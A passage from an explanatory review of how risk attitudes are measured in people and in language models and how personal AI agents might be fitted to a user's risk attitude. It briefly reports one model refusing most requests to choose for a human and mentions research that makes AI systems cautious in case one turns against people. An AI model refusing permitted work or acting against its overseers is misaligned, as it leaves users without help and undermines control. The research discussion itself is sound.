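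The difference nearly disappeared when the groups had faced the same lotteries. So formulas seem to have more of an advantage with new gambles than with new people. A personal agent usually faces new gambles, since it might learn from restaurant bookings and then have to choose a flight. However, these predictions were about groups, and a proxy has to match one person.

Results for individuals are mixed. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) compared 60 models, fitting them to people who had each made between 50 and 150 choices. A version of prospect theory predicted those people's other choices best. But a modified BEAST beat the 58 conventional models on the two sets of problems that researchers had drawn entirely at random, and the rankings changed again for people whose choices had not been used to fit the models.

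In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, Chen, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a network to represent each of 1,205 people as a list of numbers. Each person had made 64 choices. The network predicted choices better than a behavioural model with four numbers per person. However, everyone faced the same 64 gambles, so the network was not tested on the kind of unfamiliar problems that caused trouble for learned models in the study by Andrews and colleagues.

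A designer can combine a formula with a network that learns from data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) uses psychological theories to give a network a starting point when human data are scarce. Thomas and colleagues confirmed that a network trained only on the small laboratory collection overfitted, and that training it first on choices generated by BEAST helped. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the journal version of their contest paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues found that combining BEAST with machine learning predicted choices better than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. The combination also carried over well to new experiments. This is good evidence that theory remains useful even when data are plentiful.

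That lesson may not extend to options described in ordinary language, as most of the options an agent encounters will be. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) found that learned models without behavioural theory did better than theory-driven ones when the lotteries were described in words instead of numbers. A formula needs a probability and a payoff, but an agent may have only a landlord's email saying that other people are "very interested", which gives neither.

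Good fit is also weak evidence for a formula that could fit almost any set of answers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test that fits a model to randomly generated answers. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it fits them no better than a crude baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, so it would have fitted many patterns that people never show. Lotteries with more outcomes are a stricter test of it.

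Readable formulas can be as accurate as neural models, though. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a computer search to find formulas for the choices13k data. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, and one of its formulas predicted 82.4% of preferences correctly, compared with 82.33% for a neural version of prospect theory.

A user can correct her agent if its formula is readable. If its k for her is 2, the developer can tell her that it will refuse the coin bet, and she may reply that she would happily risk $100. The developer could run the same bet through a learned model, but the answer would reveal much less about what the model would do with other gambles. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a language model that predicts risky choices and gives its reasoning in words. Its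 reasoning drew on prospect theory in 113 problems and on expected utility theory in 19. Such explanations are only a partial remedy, because the reasons a language model gives aren't always the ones that produced its answer.

A formula can also predict a person's choices without describing how she thinks. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits prospect theory to the choices of language models and treats the resulting numbers as a "compact behavioral summary" rather than the mechanism behind those choices. A user's k should also be read as a summary, and the cyclist's 1.32 summarises only one answer about one trial.

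## Measuring a person's risk attitude

The cyclist could name the exact sum she would take instead of a trial, but most users of an AI agent won't have such a figure in mind. The agent's developer has to obtain evidence of their attitude to risk, which economists and psychologists call elicitation. Clatterbuck and colleagues judge methods of elicitation by their validity and reliability. A method is valid if it measures attitude to risk rather than something else, such as skill at arithmetic, and reliable if it gives much the same result when the same person repeats it. The methods that produce a number for a formula tend to be unreliable, while the more reliable ones mostly produce answers that a formula can't use directly.

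### Price lists

A multiple price list is a column of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, in which the riskier one becomes more attractive from row to row. The best-known list comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Option A, the safer gamble, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of paying their higher amount. That chance rises by ten percentage points per row, reaching 100% in the tenth.

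Option A, the safe option, has the higher average payoff in the first four rows and Option B in the last six, so a risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. A cautious person switches later, but everyone should have switched by the last row, where A pays a certain $2.00 and B a certain $3.85.

The switching point gives a range for η, the number that describes how sharply the utility curve bends in the usual formula. Six safe choices imply an η between about 0.41 and 0.68. A person with an η of 0.41 would value the two options in the sixth row equally, so someone who still takes the safe option there must have a higher η. For the seventh row, the options are equally valuable at an η of 0.68, so someone who takes the risk there must have a lower η.

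Across that range, the value of an even chance of $100 or nothing varies widely, from about $31 at an η of 0.41 to about $11 at an η of 0.68. The list also can't show which formula is right. Under Buchak's risk function, if each dollar matters equally to the person, the same six safe choices imply a k between about 1.57 and 2.25, which makes the gamble worth between $21 and $34.

Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 people, including some business school faculty, at three American universities. They also multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, and these larger payoffs were sometimes real money and sometimes hypothetical. The table gives the share of people who made each number of safe choices.

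| Safe choices | Implied η | Low stakes, real | 20 times higher, hypothetical | 20 times higher, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 to 10 | Above 0.97 | 4% | 6% | 17% |

At low stakes, 66% of people were risk-averse, 26% were risk-neutral and 8% were risk-seeking. With real payoffs 20 times higher, the figures were 81%, 13% and 6%. When the higher payoffs were hypothetical, only 56% were risk-averse and 15% were risk-seeking. Of the 93 people who faced both the real and the hypothetical higher payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious and 42 didn't change.

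Experimenters usually pay people based on one of their choices, picked at random, but the maker of an AI agent probably won't do this for a setup quiz. Without that payment, the quiz would make many users look bolder than they are when real money is at stake.

Most people in the experiment saw the low stakes first, then hypothetical high stakes and then real high stakes. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment with the same title, objected that this order could have affected the results, and Holt and Laury ran a new experiment to address this. Evidence from Germany suggests that order doesn't explain the high level of caution. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, gave 450 adults a single list of choices between an even chance of €300 or nothing and certain amounts from €0 to €190. Each person had a one in seven chance of being paid. About 78% were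 risk-averse, 13% risk-neutral and 9% risk-seeking.

### From small stakes to large ones

Someone with a fixed η makes the same number of safe choices whether the prizes are $4 or $400, and so does someone with a fixed k if each dollar matters equally to her. Holt and Laury's subjects made more safe choices when the stakes rose. In the sessions with the highest payoffs, they made an average of 5.3 safe choices at low stakes and 7.2 when the real payoffs were 90 times higher. An agent that estimated a single η or k from a user's small-stakes choices would therefore take too much risk with her savings.

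Holt and Laury used a formula with two parameters, which lets caution grow with the stakes. In their fitted version, the equivalent of η rises from about 0.33 at $3.85 to about 1.8 at $346.50. The formula closely matched the averages in their data. But under it, an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth about $77, and so is an even chance of $1 million or nothing. Holt and Laury fitted it only to payoffs of up to a few hundred dollars, so a developer shouldn't use it for a pension.

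A developer could write a list about the decisions the agent will make. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest one for flights. The safer itinerary has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16, while the riskier one has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller's choice in this row shows whether they like or dislike variation in travel time. Other rows would vary the odds or times to find where the user switches from one itinerary to the other.

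Choice lists take effort, and people make mistakes on them. In the first low-stakes task, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects went back to Option A after choosing Option B, which is inconsistent with any fixed risk attitude. In a hypothetical task, one person chose a certain $40 over a certain $77. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that the order and range of the rows influence where people switch, and they mention a slider as a simpler alternative.

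Skill with numbers may also affect the results. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tests showed no such link on average, but the results differed greatly from one test to another. A developer who used a single test might be measuring how well users handle that test rather than their attitude to risk.

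### Pairs and menus

Showing users one random pair of gambles at a time is simpler, but some pairs reveal almost nothing. For example, nearly everyone would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $5. Each answer gives only an upper or lower limit on k, so the developer needs to show many pairs and estimate k statistically from all the answers.

A menu requires the person to make only one choice. In a survey, Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine they had won €100,000 and to choose how much to invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. They could invest nothing, the full amount or any multiple of €20,000 in between. Charles Schwab's three portfolios are a menu of the same kind.

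If the €100,000 were all someone had, she should invest all of it at any η from 0 to 0.5, half at an η of 1 and about a quarter at an η of 2. An answer of €100,000 therefore doesn't show whether she is risk-neutral or mildly cautious. Under Buchak's formula, if each euro matters equally, a person with a k below about 1.58 should invest everything and a person with a higher k should invest nothing, so this simple version can't explain an answer of €40,000.

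Dohmen and colleagues counted people's existing wealth as well as the payoffs from the gambles, and the answers then mostly implied an η between 1 and 10. Holt and Laury counted only the payoffs, and their estimates were centred between about 0.3 and 0.5. The two sets of figures therefore aren't comparable, and a developer who used an η from one study in a formula designed for the other could badly misjudge a user.

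### Asking people to describe themselves

The main part of Dohmen and colleagues' study used a much simpler question. In 2004, a German survey asked 22,019 people whether, in general, they were fully prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them. They answered on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The most common answer was 5, and about 7% answered 0.

Economists have doubted such questions because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Dohmen and colleagues therefore put the same question to the 450 adults who later chose between the €300 gamble and certain amounts. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks accepted the gamble more often, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, height and many other characteristics. The answers therefore contain some information about real choices, but they may not contain much, because a study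 of 450 people can detect quite a weak relationship.

In the main survey, answers to the general question were related to holding stocks, being self-employed, playing sports and smoking. The survey also asked about risk-taking in driving, money, sport and leisure, career and health. Each of these questions was usually the best predictor of behaviour in its own area. For example, people whose willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation (about 2.2 points) higher were 34% more likely to live in a household that held stocks. Answers to the question about investing an imaginary €100,000 also predicted stockholding, but not self-employment or smoking.

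People who gave a high answer about one area tended to give high answers about the others. The correlations were typically about 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In a statistical analysis, a single score per person could account for about 60% of the variation in the six answers, which suggests a general willingness to take risks, but the remaining 40% is too much for an agent to ignore. SOEP's *Risk Aversion*, the survey's documentation, lists a further question about trusting other people, which would be useful for an agent that buys used cars from strangers.

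The answers are hard to turn into choices, though. A user who answers 5 hasn't told her agent whether to take a certain $40 instead of a 50% chance of $100. Her answer may also reflect her beliefs about the world. Two equally cautious drivers might answer differently because one thinks the roads are more dangerous.

An agent that talks to its user could ask follow-up questions or listen for clues. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that someone who often asks about worst-case scenarios may be risk-averse. In 2024 they knew of no research on how attitudes to risk show up in ordinary language, so their suggestion was a guess. A user might ask about the worst case because she is cautious, or because she has already decided to take the risk and wants to prepare.

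The wording of follow-up questions also matters. One of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples begins "Given your preference for lower risk" and then offers a longer layover with less chance of delay. This reminds the user of her supposed caution just before she chooses. A neutral question would describe both flights without mentioning her earlier answer.

### Reports and records of behaviour

An AI travel agent could ask a user how early she gets to the airport and how many flights she has missed. These questions are about real decisions, but people forget details, remember unusual or unpleasant trips best and sometimes describe themselves too favourably, although Clatterbuck and colleagues note that they may feel less pressure to impress an AI. Even an accurate answer can mislead, because someone who arrives three hours early may be afraid of missing the flight or may depend on a bus that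 runs twice a day.

Some habits are poor evidence of a general attitude to risk. Smoking can reflect addiction, and someone who doesn't own a car has little opportunity to drive recklessly.

Records from a user's trading app or inbox don't depend on her memory, and they are most useful when the agent will make the kind of decision they record. Their main weakness is that they rarely show what else she considered. Suppose she bought a fund after looking at only two. An agent that compared it with all 300 funds on the app would infer that she had rejected 298 funds she never looked at, some riskier and some safer. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend asking the user about a decision soon after she makes it, for example whether she is satisfied with a trade.

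People can also appear risk-averse when they buy and risk-seeking when they sell. Someone might pay no more than $40 for an even chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average, but refuse to sell the same chance for less than $60. Holt and Laury avoided asking for either price because earlier experiments had found large differences between the two. An agent that learned mainly from its user's sales could therefore take too many risks when buying for her.

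### How far the methods agree

If all these methods measured one attitude, people who looked bold on one would usually look bold on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* with 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 self-description scales, 8 measures of risky habits such as drinking and gambling, and 9 measures from gambles and games, most of them for money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

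The last column of the table converts each average correlation into the chance that a person is either bolder than the typical participant on both measures or more cautious on both. This assumes that scores follow bell curves. If the measures were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Chance of being on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Same self-description, six months apart | 0.68 | 74% |
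| Same report of risky habits, six months apart | 0.65 | 73% |
| Same gamble or game, six months apart | 0.46 | 65% |
| Two different self-descriptions | 0.20 | 56% |
| Self-description and risky habits | 0.13 | 54% |
| Two different gambles or games | 0.08 | 53% |
| Self-description and a gamble or game | 0.06 | 52% |

The self-descriptions agreed with each other less than in the German survey, probably because Frey and colleagues included scales for impulsiveness and thrill-seeking as well as direct questions about risk. They also extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what the measures have in common. People's scores on this factor six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, much higher than for most individual measures. But the factor explained little or none of the variation in gambles and games.

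*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) looks more closely at six of the paid tests that the same 1,507 people took. Nobody counted as risk-seeking on a test in which people earned money by pumping up a simulated balloon that could burst, but 79% did on a card game. Only 13% of people were classified the same way, as risk-averse or risk-seeking, on all six tests, compared with the 9% expected if the results were shuffled at random. The highest correlation between any two tests was 0.34, between Holt and Laury's list and another set of price lists.

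Pedroni and colleagues fitted a more complicated formula, prospect theory, to three of the tests, but the results still disagreed. The typical person gave losses 1.64 times the weight of gains in one test, 1.36 times in another and 0.43 times in the card game. A developer who calibrated an agent with the card game would conclude that most people give more weight to gains than to losses.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in long-running studies. They estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported habits and 0.25 for gambles and similar tasks. Reliability for habits ranged from 0.18 for ethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. The average correlation between different measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two self-descriptions,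 but about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

Bagaïni and colleagues also found that people's descriptions of their own risk attitude are most stable in middle age, and that a person's answers agree less as the time between measurements grows. An agent would therefore need to ask its user about her risk attitude again from time to time, especially if she is young.

These results favour self-description, contrary to what many economists expected. *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls it ironic that people's own accounts are more stable and better at predicting behaviour than carefully controlled experiments. Frey and colleagues suggest this may be because people answer general questions by remembering episodes from their lives. Their answers would then summarise years of decisions rather than the single one recorded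 by a laboratory gamble.

### Measurement error

The economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv argue that much of the apparent inconsistency in experiments is measurement error. If people misread a row or click carelessly, two tests of the same attitude will give different results even though the attitude hasn't changed. They propose asking for the same information twice, in slightly different ways, and using one answer to correct for the noise in the other.

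Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

In Frey and colleagues' study, the average correlation between self-descriptions and gambles or games was 0.06. Reliability was about 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for gambles or games. Dividing 0.06 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives a true correlation of about 0.11. The corrected correlation between two different gambles or games is about 0.17. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and also found that the gap between self-descriptions and behaviour remained.

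The argument that noise explains the disagreement between measures is stronger on Bagaïni and colleagues' figures. Gambles and similar tasks had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another and a reliability of only 0.25, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 without noise, so noise could explain most of the disagreement between gambles. This calculation is crude because it combines averages from different studies, and correcting for noise can exaggerate the correlation when reliability is so low. Even so, the correction raises the correlation between gambles and self-descriptions only from about 0.1 to about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Noise is therefore a plausible reason for some of the disagreement between gambles, but not for most of the gap between gambles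 and self-descriptions.

Repeating a measure should reduce noise. If the errors are independent, a user would have to take a test with a reliability of 0.25 about five times to match a single self-description with a reliability of 0.61. It may take more repetitions in practice. When Frey and colleagues combined several kinds of lottery into one score, that score wasn't much more stable over six months than the separate tests.

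Adaptive questioning uses each answer to choose the next question. To find what a 50% chance of $100 is worth to someone, an agent could first offer her a certain $50 instead. If she takes it, the next offer is $25, and if she doesn't, it is $75. Five answers narrow the range from $100 to about $3. But a careless mistake on the first answer confines the search to the wrong half of the range, and later answers can't correct it.

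Dynamically optimised questioning avoids this by treating each answer as uncertain evidence. Suppose an agent thinks a user's k is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and that people choose in line with their attitude 85% of the time. It offers her a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. She should accept if her k is 1 and refuse if it is 2. If she refuses, the probability that her k is 2 rises to 85%. A second refusal of a similar bet would raise it to 97%, while an acceptance would return it to 50%. The agent then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty about k the most.

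Adapting the questions to a person's earlier answers saves the user time and makes the estimate more precise, but it can't make the questions more relevant. One of Pedroni and colleagues' six tests adapted its lotteries to each person's answers, and its correlations with the other five ranged from 0.08 to 0.26.

### Guessing from age and sex

An agent with a new user could start from the average attitude of people like her. Women in the German survey were less willing to take risks than men in every area, and older people were less willing than younger ones. Taller people and those with highly educated parents were more willing. Clatterbuck and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report the opposite for height and parents' education, so an agent that followed their summary would adjust its estimate in the wrong direction for both.

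Even correct group averages are a poor guide to an individual's attitude to risk. Men and women differed on the general question by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more cautious than a randomly chosen man about 57% of the time. Sex, age and height together explained 12% of the variation in answers, so knowing all three would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's answer only from about 2.4 points to about 2.25.

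The difference between men and women can also depend on the method. In Holt and Laury's experiment, men made about 0.5 fewer safe choices than women on average when stakes were low, but the difference disappeared when the stakes were high and real, which is when a wrong default would do the most damage.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that such defaults stereotype people instead of treating them as individuals. They also point out that the errors could distribute advantages unevenly. Suppose a developer gave men Schwab's moderate portfolio by default and women the conservative one. Over the years in Schwab's table, the same sum would have grown to about 1.7 times as much in the moderate portfolio as in the conservative one. Many of the women who ended up with less would have been no more cautious than the average man. More accurate defaults would reduce this unfairness, but asking each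 person a single question about their willingness to take risks would reduce it more easily.

The objection is weaker when an average serves only as a starting point and the user can quickly replace it. But users who never notice a default may be the least likely to change it. Since demographic facts add so little information, a developer gains little by taking that risk. A developer who needs a starting point could use the average for the whole population.

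### Stated, revealed and endorsed attitudes

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a user's stated preferences, which she reports, from her revealed preferences, which best explain her behaviour. They also describe deep preferences, which would best satisfy her deepest values and commitments. Makins's idea of a risk attitude that a patient endorses on reflection is close to a deep preference, though a person might endorse an attitude that doesn't serve her values.

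Self-descriptions and hypothetical gambles are evidence of a user's stated attitude to risk, while trading records and gambles for real money are evidence of their revealed attitude. Reports of past behaviour are partly evidence of each, because the behaviour was real but the user chooses how to describe it. A population average isn't evidence of what any particular user says, does or endorses.

When what a person says about risk disagrees with what she does, better measurement may not show which one the agent should follow. For example, a user might rate her willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 but have kept all her savings in a deposit account for ten years. She may be wrong about herself, which would be a reason to ignore her rating. But she may also be bold about travel and careers and cautious about money, or she may never have got round to investing, and neither of these is a reason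 to ignore it.

None of the standard methods measures whether a person is content with her attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because they are the hardest to elicit, and suggest that developers protect them with limits that don't depend on what the user says. That may be right for her deepest values, but an agent can at least ask about particular decisions. It could tell this user that her savings have stayed in the account for ten years, then ask whether she is happy with that and whether she wants the agent to keep them there.

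The two questions can have different answers, as they would for the nervous man selling his car. Her answers would also be self-reports, and she might give the ones that sound most sensible. But unlike a choice between $2.00 and $3.85, they would be about what the agent should do with her savings.

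## Fitting an agent to the measurements

Once a developer has a user's answers, test choices or trading records, they can fit an agent to the attitude to risk found in them. Most personal agents run on a large language model, a system trained to predict text. Such a model tends towards caution or boldness before it learns anything about the user, and a poorly fitted agent may follow that tendency instead of the user's own.

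### The attitude a model starts with

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a choice between an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a guaranteed number of tokens. The guaranteed offer rose one token at a time, so a risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the offer between 9 and 10 tokens, which puts its certainty equivalent at about 9.5. The models chose for themselves and for an unnamed human whose preferences they had to guess. The table shows six of the models.

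| Model | Certainty equivalent, choosing for itself | Certainty equivalent, choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

A user who told her agent nothing about herself could therefore get a risk-neutral agent or a fairly cautious one, depending on which model it ran on. Opus 5 was also more cautious with larger gambles. When the possible results were 50% above or below the average, it gave up about 5% of the average for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. In the usual formula for a curved utility function, this corresponds to η rising from about 0.4 to about 1.1.

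OpenAI's models have become more risk-neutral over time. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models work out the average and act on it. An agent that did this would send Kate to Restaurant A. When the models chose the option with the higher average, 35% of GPT-4o's replies ignored the story around the gamble, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's.

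Opus 5's choices depended more on the story, and it was strongly risk-averse in about half of the realistic scenarios. It was also the least stable of four leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues call it the most stable, but their figures measure spread, so a higher figure means less stability. Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the offers appeared together or separately. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69% of the time when asked to choose for a human.

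Safety training may instead push models towards caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2% to 8% in its appetite for risk.

Copies of one model also vary less in their attitude to risk than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 100 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people in a foraging game with predators. The standard deviation of the risk parameter was 0.19 among the agents and 0.33 among the people. Without calibration, a very bold user and a very timid one would get much the same agent.

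### Fitting a formula to a model

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested six small open models to see whether any standard formula describes how a model chooses. All six scored as "average" on a 13-question risk questionnaire from financial planning, but they differed when choosing between pairs of randomly generated lotteries.

Wang and colleagues fitted many families of utility function to these choices, including prospect theory's. They assumed that a model usually picks the option with the higher expected utility, U, but sometimes doesn't:

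P(risky option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [U(risky) − U(safe)]))

Here β measures consistency. If the risky option is better by 1 unit, a model with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a model with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time.

The best formula predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. For a related model trained to reason step by step, the best formula predicted only 60%, when guessing would get about half right. A risk parameter for that model would mean very little. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the fit before interpreting the numbers. This is good advice for human users too.

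### Copying the user's choices

Clatterbuck and colleagues match each kind of evidence to a way of learning from it: records of behaviour to imitation, self-descriptions to prompting, and choices between options to learning from ratings. The table separates two forms of imitation. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Method | Input | What changes | Output | Typical failure |
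|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying choices | Situations and what the user chose | The model's weights | A prediction of her next choice | Learns the form of the examples |
| Inferring the reward | The same records | An estimate of her goals and risk attitude | Goals to pursue in new situations | Several explanations fit equally well |
| Prompting | A description in words | Only the text the model reads | Behaviour that follows the description | Right direction, wrong amount |
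| Learning from ratings | Pairs of options and the one she prefers | A scoring model, or the weights directly | A ranking of new options | Needs many ratings and may not carry over |

Suppose Kate's inbox contains 60 restaurant bookings. To train a model to copy her choices, a developer gives it the options she had each evening and measures the probability it assigns to the booking she made. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. After many rounds, the model predicts Kate's choices well on evenings like those 60, but it has no separate record of why she made them.

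A language model trained on examples of choices can learn the format of the examples as well as the choices. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had learned a cautious attitude from multiple-choice gambles. When asked to divide a budget freely, with no options listed, these models often replied in their old answer format and put the whole budget on the gamble.

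Putting the examples in the prompt takes less compute than changing the weights. Wang and colleagues gave their models up to 40 sample choices this way, but more examples didn't make the models better at matching the target attitude.

### Inferring the reward behind the choices

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to work out what the person was trying to achieve. The developer guesses the person's goals, predicts how someone with those goals would behave, and corrects the guess by comparing the prediction with what the person did. Many versions assume that people choose whatever gives the best result on average, so a driver who brakes early out of caution looks like one who enjoys going slowly.

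Risk-sensitive versions also estimate her attitude to risk. One approach assumes that a cautious person acts as if the odds were the worst in some range around the real ones. Suppose a motorway takes 30 minutes, or 90 if there is a jam, and the chance of a jam is 10%. The motorway averages 36 minutes, but a driver chooses a back road that always takes 40. She is acting as if the chance of a jam were at least one in six. If she switches to the motorway when roadworks lengthen the back road to 50 minutes, she is acting as if the chance were below one in three. Each choice narrows the estimate of the chance she acts on, which now lies between one in six and one in three.

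*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) applies this idea to people's driving. Its model predicted their behaviour better than one based on averages, especially when their own car was in danger. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) sped up the process by choosing situations likely to show where a person's range ends.

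### Three reasons to leave early for the airport

The driver on the back road might simply believe that jams are common. We can't tell from her choices whether she thinks the chance of a jam is 25%, or knows it is 10% and plans as if it were 25%. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

Suppose Kate always leaves early for the airport and spends an extra hour in the terminal. If she left later, she would miss her flight whenever there was a traffic jam, which happens 10% of the time. Count the hour of waiting as a loss of 1 and a missed flight as a loss of 8. The average loss from leaving later is then 0.8, so a well-informed, risk-neutral person who dislikes waiting would do it.

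Kate may leave early because she is cautious, which under Buchak's risk function requires a k above about 1.27. She may instead be risk-neutral but think the chance of a jam is more than 12.5%. Or she may like airports and look forward to an hour there with a book. Even a thousand early departures would fit all three explanations, but the explanations lead to different predictions about her other choices.

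| Why Kate leaves early | If she learns that the chance of a jam is 10% | If a jam is impossible | Effect on restaurant bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Still leaves early | Leaves later | May prefer a certain table |
| Pessimism about traffic | Leaves later | Leaves later | None |
| Liking for airports | Still leaves early | Still leaves early | None |

If the developer assumes that Kate knows the real odds, the agent will record her pessimism as caution and apply it to her savings. The agent would do better to show her the traffic data and see whether she changes her plans, or to ask her why she leaves so early.

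The problem also affects tests of AI models. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate their models' risk attitudes from the value the models put on larger amounts.

### Describing the user in a prompt

Prompting adds an instruction about risk to the task and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example "Make a restaurant reservation for me, and be risk averse!"

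In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to play different roles and choose from Holt and Laury's list of gambles, 35 times for each role. One role was a "highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual", and another was an adventurous person who loves risk. Most models changed their choices in the right direction for the role, but DeepSeek-chat's choices moved in the wrong direction and Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

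That second result is odd, because Wang and colleagues greatly changed the same Llama model's answers with similar prompts. On their questionnaire, where 18 or less is low risk tolerance and 33 or more is high, it scored 14.7 when told to be cautious and 42.2 when told to be aggressive. The questionnaire describes everyday situations, while Holt and Laury's list consists of probabilities and small payoffs. Perhaps the model could answer everyday questions in character but couldn't work out where that character would switch on the list. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues similarly found that models matched a described person's attitude in simple settings but did worse in complex ones.

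An instruction to "be cautious" also doesn't specify how cautious to be. The prompts in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) are more exact. The risk-neutral one tells the model that it would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Such prompts strongly changed the models' bids in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even though a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, however she feels about risk. Models told to be risk-averse bid 4.71 too low on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction, and Claude bid 8.40 too high when told to seek risk. An agent buying concert tickets could therefore lose an auction because its user once said she was careful with money. Clatterbuck and colleagues had warned that models apply instructions too widely.

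Dhoot and colleagues wrote a longer description, which they call a constitution. It includes statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and an exact formula, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. They either put the description in the prompt or trained the model to behave as if the prompt always contained it. All four models followed the prompt easily, but Google's two Gemma models learned the description through training much better than the two Qwen models.

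For the two Qwen models, the trained description worked better than training on example choices when the format of the questions changed. The best versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples. For the Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly favourable. Statements about character worked better than step-by-step rules, and adding worked examples to the description usually made it less effective.

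These results come from research with a different aim. Dhoot and colleagues want AI systems to be cautious about their own resources, because a cautious system that turned against people might accept a modest payment to cooperate. Their formula values a 50% chance of $1 million at about $69, which is too cautious for almost any human user. The caution that the Gemma models learned also carried over only weakly to decisions about another person's money, which are the decisions a proxy makes.

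A developer can also change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which requires no description or retraining. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives such a pattern from a model's choices between gambles. The change carried over to quite different tasks, including writing about risk.

### Learning from ratings

To learn from ratings, an agent shows its user two options and asks which she prefers. A scoring model predicts her answer using the equation Wang and colleagues used for noisy choices, with a learned score in place of utility. Suppose the model scores a risky flight 1 point higher than a safe one. With a β of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that Kate will choose the risky flight. If she chooses the safe one, training reduces the difference between the two scores. Once the scores predict her answers well, the developer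 trains the agent to choose options with high scores.

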